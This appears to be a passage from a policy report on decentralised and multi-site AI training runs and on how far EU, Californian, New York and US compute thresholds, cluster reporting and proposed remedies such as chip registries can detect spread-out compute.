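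Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI and its collaborators described in March 2026, was seven times as large. Anyone could join without approval, and a blockchain system rewarded those who contributed useful work. In each round, participants trained separately for 30 steps, or 20 minutes. A validator program used samples of text to test whether their updates improved the model, and chose up to 20 updates. It chose 16.9 on average, and at least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange of updates took 70 seconds, which kept the chips working 94.5 percent of the time.

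The reported link speeds do not fit these times. The paper gives limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At those speeds, a participant would need about two and a half minutes to upload its 2 GB update and about ten minutes to download the updates of the 19 others. If the speeds are in megabytes per second instead, the downloads would take about 76 seconds, which is close to the reported time. Participants would then have needed connections of about 4 gigabits per second, which are common in data centres but not in homes.

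Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are faster than the H100 and so also need an American licence for export to China. Each chip was above the licence limit by itself, unlike the PCs in a Beowulf cluster. *Orion-100B*, a post by Macrocosmos, another company in the field, puts the cost at about $50 an hour for each participant and says almost no one can join on those terms. Together, twenty participants would pay about $24,000 a day.

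Lidin and colleagues compared both models with models trained in single data centres. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of their seven tests: ARC-Challenge (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). The FLOP figures assume 6 operations per parameter per token of text, the rule behind Epoch AI's estimate for INTELLECT-1.

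| Model | Trained over | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Data centre | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²² | 45.1 | 76.2 | 41.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
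| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

INTELLECT-1 scored below the smaller Llama 2 on all seven tests, though narrowly on some. Covenant-72B beat the larger Llama 2 on two tests and K2, an open research model, on three, though it was trained with somewhat less computing than either. Psyche Consilience, another internet-trained model, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, but it scored 24.2 on MMLU, about what guessing among four answers would give.

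The comparison with Llama 2 does not show how much slow links reduced Covenant-72B's performance, because Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 and later developers had better training text to choose from. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled. To isolate the effect, they would have had to train the same model on the same text in one data centre. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, called Covenant-72B a standard language model that would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

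### Dividing the model among participants

In DiLoCo and its variants, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model, so the least well-equipped participant that a project accepts sets the maximum model size, as Macrocosmos points out. In pipeline parallelism, each participant instead holds only some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to whoever holds the next ones. This ordinarily works worse over slow links, because data has to cross them many times within each step. But Epoch AI notes that as a model gets wider, the computing in each layer grows with the square of the width, while the data passed between layers grows only in proportion to it. Larger models therefore spend a smaller share of their time on communication.

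The start-up Pluralis Research used this method for Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages and compressed the data sent between stages about a hundredfold. Computers holding the same stage occasionally averaged a small part of their parameters to keep their copies in agreement while training continued. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained the model on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

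Pluralis-8B is the closest of these runs to a Beowulf cluster, since it used largely mass-market parts. It also has the best-controlled comparison, because the team trained a reference model centrally, and the distributed run came within a small margin of it. The distributed run processed 63 percent as much text per unit of computing power as a system of H100s in a data centre, because its machines were scattered and unreliable. But it used only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than half as much as INTELLECT-1 and about a twentieth as much as Covenant-72B.

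The largest later run by number of parameters is Orion-100B, which its developer, Macrocosmos, presents as the arrival of distributed training at the scale of 100 billion parameters. The parameter count comes from Macrocosmos's own announcement, and it isn't enough to work out how much computing the run used. A model of that size would have to process about 800 billion tokens to exceed Covenant-72B's total computing.

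Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and developers reward its better attempts, suits slow links better than any of these methods. Participants can generate attempts separately with a slightly outdated copy of the model, and they send back mostly text, which is tiny compared with a gradient. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes such a run with a 32-billion-parameter model, and according to Epoch AI more than 800 nodes took part. However, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite tests in which the trained model seemed to do worse than the one it started from, though they say the cause may be a general weakness of this kind of training.

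### One company with several data centres

Writers use "distributed" and "decentralised" for two different arrangements. Kryś and colleagues propose using "distributed training" when one organisation coordinates chips at several sites, and "decentralised training" when a community supplies the chips without central control. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both. Pluralis-8B does not fully fit either definition, since anyone could join but a program run by Pluralis decided whom to admit and which part of the model each machine would hold.

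Large companies already train models across sites. Kryś and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though neither company has published the distances between its data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, also from 2025, adds that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

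The main motive for spreading training over separate sites is electricity. A utility may be able to supply several hundred megawatts at each of many places but not several gigawatts at one. Epoch AI examined whether a company could use 10 gigawatts spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, located next to gas power plants with spare capacity and joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. It assumed ordinary data parallelism, in which the sites exchange data after every training step. This is harder to do over long distances than DiLoCo, which exchanges data less often.

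The imagined system has about 3.7 million chips and does 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times as much as was used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run at the time. The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. If each step processes 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs about 1.8 million steps, which leaves about 4.8 seconds for each. To keep the delay below 5 percent of that time, the sites must finish each exchange in about a quarter of a second.

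Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient is 144 trillion bytes, which takes about 190 milliseconds to send over links of 6 Pbit/s (6 million billion bits per second). Together these delays come to about 220 milliseconds, just under the limit. Such a link would be 60 million times as fast as the 100 Mbit/s in the earlier example and 30 times as fast as one of the large cables under the Atlantic. Yet Epoch AI estimated that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the roughly $90 billion cost of building the data centres.

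The parts of this plan exist, but no one has built or tested the whole. The number of tokens per step is extrapolated from much smaller runs. If it is too high, the sites will have to exchange data more often, over even faster links. The finding that distance adds little delay is more certain, because it follows from the speed of light in fibre.

Epoch AI did not expect companies to spread training over separate sites if they could avoid it, because long links can fail, each site needs its own permits, and a future training method might need more communication than the links could carry. It thought companies would prefer single sites up to about a gigawatt and would link several sites for totals above 10 gigawatts. Microsoft was already planning a network for training across distant sites. For a company on that scale, the amount of computing in one place no longer firmly limits the size of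 a training run.

### How much computing could volunteers collect?

Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs of 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than Grok 4, which used roughly 5 × 10²⁶. Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within that range, so the gap had not narrowed when the project published its results. The gap has probably widened since, if the largest runs overall have kept growing about fivefold a year.

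Epoch AI calculated that stronger compression would let the participants in INTELLECT-1 train a model 8 times as large over the same links. Developers normally give a larger model proportionally more text, so training it would take about 64 times as much computing. Covenant-72B supports the first part of this calculation, because it was about 7 times as large as INTELLECT-1. But it was trained on about the same amount of text, so it used only about 8 times as much computing, well short of what the calculation allowed.

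The harder problem is therefore finding enough chips. Covenant-72B's network, the largest that Epoch AI found, ran at an effective 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in late 2025, about 300 times slower than a leading AI data centre. Low-communication training does not reduce the number of operations a model needs. If anything, it adds some, because a developer has to make up for the quality lost by using many copies of the model. It therefore doesn't help a developer stay under legal thresholds that count total FLOP.

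The largest decentralised runs had nevertheless grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. If these runs and those of the largest companies both kept growing at their recent rates, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

To judge whether the trend could last, Epoch AI looked at how much computing other projects had gathered from scattered owners. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s during the Covid pandemic. At that speed, it could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the computing used to train the leading models of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI also looked at Bitcoin, whose participants own about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

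These comparisons show what people have been willing to supply for other purposes, and neither transfers easily to AI. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation and model training are very different kinds of work, so the speed of one is a poor guide to the speed of the other. Bitcoin miners earn money directly from their machines, while a project that trains a model and gives it away needs another source of funding.

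Epoch AI concluded that decentralised runs could grow between 50-fold and 5,000-fold and that their fast growth could last three to six years. At 20-fold a year, however, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. By then, the largest companies' runs would have reached about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP if they had kept growing fivefold a year, and a run on a network as large as Bitcoin's would still be about 20 times smaller. Epoch AI did not expect decentralised training to reach the frontier this decade.

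Measurements so far cover much smaller systems than any of these projections. Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with ordinary training for up to eight copies, and Covenant-72B combined the work of at most 20 participants at a time. A network like Folding@home would have hundreds of thousands of participants. They could reduce the number of copies by grouping their machines. Pluralis did this by dividing each copy among several computers, but its model had only 8.6 billion parameters. Companies can also adopt any method that works, as Google has with DiLoCo, and apply it to far more chips.

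## Can training-run and cluster thresholds capture spread-out compute?

Some laws count the total operations used to train an AI model, wherever the chips are. This removes the gap that let clusters escape the computer controls of the 1990s. But regulators still have to find out that a large training run has taken place, and the European Union, California and New York all rely on developers to do the counting.

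### Chips, sites and totals

A rule can limit the speed of one chip or machine, the speed of everything at one site, or the total number of operations that go into one model. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, while the total is measured in FLOP and also depends on how long the chips run.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for the total:

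training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of one chip × share of peak speed achieved.

Suppose a developer runs 120,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 25 days, or 2.16 million seconds. The Commission's examples use a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 and assume that chips achieve half their peak. At that rate, the run would use about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows what happens if the developer divides the chips equally among ten sites.

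| What the rule measures | Limit, for comparison | All chips at one site | Ten sites of 12,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one chip | TPP of 4,800 (US export licence) | about 16,000 | about 16,000 |
| Speed of one site | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (US order of 2023) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ each |
| Operations spent on the model | 10²⁶ FLOP (California and New York) | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

Spreading the chips across sites lowers only the figure for each site. The chip limit applies either way, but it would also apply to someone who bought a single H100. The training run's total compute would also stay the same if the developer kept 12,000 chips at one site and ran them for 250 days.

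Unlike the CTP formula, this formula has no network exclusion, so a regulator who knew about all ten sites would have to add them up.

The harder problem is finding out how many operations a training run used. The manufacturer's documents were enough to calculate a computer's CTP, but a chip's documents can't show how many operations it will perform to train a particular model, since the same chip can train one model this month and answer users' questions with another the next. Calculating the total requires adding up the work of all the chips, and usually only the developer knows what they did.

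### What the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The company responsible for it must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's guidelines on how it interprets the Act are not binding, but it bases its enforcement on them.

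Developers must generally count every operation that contributes to the model's abilities, including those used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the operations used to generate all 100 count. Every operation has the same weight, whereas TPP weights operations on longer numbers more heavily.

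The guidelines also cover models made by merging or averaging separately trained copies, as in DiLoCo. If eight groups of chips each use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train their own copies, the compute counted for the finished model is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold even though each group's share is well below it.

Some work does not count, including research experiments, safety tests and the training of helper models that only score the main model's answers. When developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model, a method called distillation, they also leave the parent's training out of the smaller model's count. If the parent took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the smaller model 5 × 10²⁴, the smaller model is below the threshold, though some of its ability comes from the parent. The parent's training is counted separately, but the parent's developer has EU duties only if it puts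 the parent on the European market. So the definition leaves a gap regardless of where the chips are.

Developers must estimate total compute before the main training run begins. If they expect to cross the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate and explaining how they made it. The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent, so a developer who calculates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith might use 1.04 × 10²⁵ without having notified the Commission. Developers therefore have to keep checking their compute use during training.

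The duty to count compute falls on the "provider", which is normally the company, wherever it is based, that develops a model and puts it on the European market under its own name. When several organisations train a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself, and the Commission decides case by case.

Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet, used 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the EU threshold of 10²⁵. But the Commission normally treats a model that generates text as general-purpose, with lighter duties, if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP. If the project offered the model in Europe, its coordinator would probably be the provider, and the participants would not each have to count their share. If internet training kept growing 20-fold a year, the largest such run would reach 10²⁵ FLOP about a year after Covenant-72B.

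The rule would be harder to apply to a project with no coordinator. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training network was fully decentralised yet, but some developers were aiming for it. If they succeeded, a regulator could see the finished model without finding anyone responsible for it.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For an original of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. Partners cannot use this rule to divide up one run, because work done on the original provider's behalf counts towards the original model. But several independent companies could each add a little less than a third and together might change the model a great deal. The Commission says few modifications reach the limit at present.

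The Commission can also classify a model as high-risk because of its abilities or impact, even if its training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer hid part of its training but released the model in Europe, strong test results could still bring it under the rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that do not comply.

### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. The law does not specify where the chips must be. A company that trains such a model, called a "frontier developer", must publish a short report before releasing it and notify the state of serious safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates earned more than $500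 million in the previous year, it must also publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of its assessments.

California's definition is less clear about shared training runs. It describes a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained or begun to train such a model and who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. Suppose ten organisations each contribute 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to one model. The model exceeds the threshold, but each organisation has used only a fifth of the threshold. The chapter does not define "person", so a court might have to decide whether the ten count as one.

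The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions, including the 10²⁶ threshold, but its definition of a person includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", so the ten organisations would probably count as one developer. The act exempts accredited colleges in the state that are doing academic research. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

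Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and they add companies' revenues together only when the companies are under common control. A group of unrelated start-ups or volunteers that trained a very large model would therefore have lighter duties than a single company above the threshold. New York's fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to the large developers.

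Neither state requires cloud companies to count the compute their customers use. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that firms that only use, license or host other companies' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. A company that rents out 20,000 chips therefore has no duty under either state's law to ask whether its customer is crossing the threshold.

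The documents developers publish would not help an outsider check the count either. California requires a pre-release report to list the model's languages, intended uses and release date, among other things, but does not require the number of operations. Large developers in New York must file a statement giving their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The EU's notification does include the number, but it is the developer's own estimate.

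California's legislature evidently saw the problem, and it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

### The American cluster test of 2023

A large data centre is much harder to hide than a training run, so reports on data centres could help officials check what developers tell them. The United States briefly required reports on both. *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second.

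The machines in a reportable cluster had to be in one data centre and connected by links faster than 100 Gbit/s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the same figures for speed and links. Some accounts give 300 Gbit/s, which appears to come from a rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 to carry out the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. A site with 50,000 H100s would not have been reportable, though at half its peak speed it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 47 days. The developer would still have had to report the training run, but officials would have had no site report to compare it with.

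The cluster threshold would have worked better on the largest companies' plans. In Epoch AI's hypothetical 23-site system, each site averages about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, so most or all of the sites would have been reportable. Covenant-72B's whole network ran at less than a hundredth of the threshold, and each participant supplied only a tiny part of that.

The 2023 test applied to each data centre separately. The November 2026 rule on rented chips counts linked data centres together, but it covers only sites that serve Chinese-owned customers, so it does not give the government a general list of large clusters.

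Ansari argues that the 2023 order showed governments can run this kind of reporting, but concedes that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to evade the rules. The order lasted less than 15 months, so it is weak evidence even that governments can run such a system.

### Compute structuring

Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a training run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees a suspiciously large workload. The practice resembles structuring in banking, the offence of splitting a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid a report.

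A developer who structures a run has the same obligations under the European and American laws, because the total compute is the same, but others are less likely to notice. Low-communication training makes structuring more practical because the parts of the run no longer need fast links to one another. A provider might notice that a customer's chips regularly exchange data with chips elsewhere, but it would need other providers' records to know what this meant. Kryś and colleagues thought that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was too slow to deal with the risk, though they were unsure how likely anyone was to try structuring.

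Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concluded from a simulation that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed existing training thresholds using only small, unreported sites. In the simulation, the cost rises steeply with scale, and the largest cases go far beyond anything tested.

Whether a developer would train in small pieces to avoid a threshold depends on what the threshold triggers. Under California's law, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP has to publish documents and report incidents, and the maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million. The extra computing needed to train in small pieces would cost far more than that, and a large company would find it hard to keep secret. The laws in force today therefore give companies little reason to try. A ban on large training runs, or a rule that denied a country's companies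 the chips, would give them a much stronger reason.

Detection remains the weak point. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check whether a figure is accurate or whether a developer has left out a run.

### Is computing too general to control?

Some sceptics think the whole approach is mistaken. They argue that computing is a general capability, because the same chips forecast weather, make films and train models, and because people can always combine smaller amounts of it. The 2001 CSIS study reached much the same conclusion about the computers of its time.

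Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a narrower case about AI chips. It argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, for three reasons:

- Demand is so strong that smugglers move chips through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.
- Developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing.
- Countries gain as much from spreading AI through their economies as from building the largest models, and smaller models are often good enough for that.

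Chatham House concludes that people will find a way around any single point of control. It still proposes compute thresholds for training, combined with checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud and limits on the questions users can put to models, because getting around all three would be much harder.

Smuggling is a problem for export licences, but operations on smuggled chips still count toward a training threshold if officials learn of the run. The value of small models is a reason to care about more than the largest training runs, but it does not make those runs harder to count.

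Better training methods are a more serious objection. Rahman cites an estimate that they reduce the computing needed for a given result about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and California's threshold would no longer cover it, even if it were trained at a single site.

Governments also face pressure to raise thresholds. Training runs have grown so fast that Grok 4 used about 50 times the EU threshold, and Ansari reports that some researchers want the EU to raise it to 10²⁶. In the 1990s, progress in chips gave officials reasons only to raise the limit. Regulators of training runs have a reason to raise the threshold, because more models cross it, and a reason to lower it, because models below it become more capable. The Commission can change its threshold, but the Act doesn't specify when or by how much.

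Spreading the work out does not reduce the computing a model needs, which is the best reply to the sceptics and one that Kryś and colleagues also make. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at half of peak speed takes about 23,400 H100s, whether they are in one building or hundreds. Chips like these are much harder to buy unnoticed than the PCs in a 1990s cluster. A developer could use a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, but the model would probably be out of date by the time it was finished.

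This reply addresses the worry about spreading computing out, but not the objection about better methods, which do reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

### Possible remedies

Every remedy tries to give someone other than the developer a view of the total. The table compares the main ones.

| Remedy | What it could reach | Cost to ordinary users | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Rented chips only | Low, if checks start at large totals | Billing records exist, but providers do not pool them |
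| Low cluster thresholds | Rented and privately owned sites | High at the lowest proposed level | Needs new laws, but little new technology |
| Chip registry | Chips sold after it starts, and older ones that owners declare | Low, unless it includes gaming cards | Needs new laws, but little new technology |
| Location verification | Chips that can answer location checks | Low, apart from privacy | Proposed |
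| Counters built into chips | New chips only | Low | About 5 to 8 years away |
| Whistleblowing | Whatever staff know | None | Protected by law in California |
| Inspections | Sites that officials already suspect | Low | Depends on a lead and legal powers |

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or programs. At half of peak speed, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million H100 hours. A provider that started checking customers at 1 percent of that, or 56,000 hours, would not check a small company that rents eight chips for a month, which uses fewer than 6,000 hours.

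A cloud provider can easily total the compute that a customer rents from it, but it cannot see what the customer rents elsewhere. Providers would have to share their totals with each other or with a regulator for warnings to catch customers who split up their compute to stay below a threshold. Also, no cloud provider has records of the chips that a developer owns.

Software can also help providers tell what customers are doing. Ansari cites a test in which a program identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But many of its flags could be wrong if AI training is rare. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 workloads were AI training, and the program were wrong 5 percent of the time about both AI training and other workloads, it would correctly flag 95 workloads and wrongly flag 495. Only about one flag in six would be right. Checking only the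 largest workloads would help. But accuracy falls when customers spread training among providers, and nobody has properly tested such programs against customers who try to fool them.

Utilities already measure electricity use, which can reveal large training runs at the biggest sites but reveals little about small ones. Training the BLOOM language model used about 3,600 kWh a day, or 150 kilowatts on average, roughly as much as 120 American homes. Electricity use alone also cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

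Governments could require owners to register much smaller clusters. Rahman describes a draft international agreement, proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025, that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs of 10²² FLOP or more. It would also require every cluster faster than 16 H100s to be registered.

Two ordinary eight-chip servers would reach that limit. Each INTELLECT-1 participant would have been below it, but Covenant-72B's participants would probably have been above it, because their B200 chips are more than twice as fast as H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Many universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies that have no interest in training large models would probably exceed it too. The burden on them might be acceptable under a treaty that treated advanced AI as a grave danger, but it is hard to justify for laws that mainly require developers to publish reports. Rahman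 recommends a limit on memory as well as speed, because training a large model needs a lot of both.

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and when it changes hands or goes out of use. It suits spread-out training particularly well, because such training usually takes more chips than training in one place, and the registry would list each chip wherever it was. A registry could not have kept up with the PCs of the 1990s, but it is much more realistic for AI chips, which cost thousands of dollars each and come from few manufacturers.

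Deciding which chips to register is difficult. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card exceeds the American export limit, so a registry that used that limit would include people who bought the card to play games. A registry that left out gaming cards would miss runs like Pluralis-8B, which mostly used them. Training that model took about a four-hundredth of the compute in the EU threshold, so for now leaving gaming cards out looks like the better choice. Officials would also have to find chips that had already been shipped, including some that were smuggled.

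To verify its location, a chip could respond to coded messages from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in China. In April 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places.

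Location reporting would help most with smuggling. It would show roughly where a chip is, but not what it is doing or which other chips it is working with. Rahman is more optimistic and argues that, if most AI chips had the feature, officials could trace the sites in a spread-out run and would notice if many chips stopped reporting.

Manufacturers could build tamper-resistant circuits into chips to count operations, the quantity that training thresholds use, or to stop the chip when a licence runs out. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, which together would take up at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and another four years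 for enough buyers to have them. Even then, each counter would record only one chip's work, so someone would still have to find out which chips had worked on the same model.

Whistleblowers may be the most practical way to learn about a hidden training run. A project spread over many sites needs staff to buy, install and repair the machines, and the longer it lasts, the more chances there are for someone to report it. According to Mayer Brown (2025), California's law protects certain employees of frontier developers who report problems. However, someone who works only for a cloud company that rents out the chips is not an employee of the developer, and New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

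Inspectors need to know where to go, and even at the right address they may learn little, as American officials found with exported computers in the 1990s. An inspector who finds a few dozen chips at one site may be unable to tell whether they are training a small model or part of a huge one. A visit would be more useful if the inspector already had the cloud provider's records, or a registry entry showing that the same owner had similar chips at twenty other addresses.
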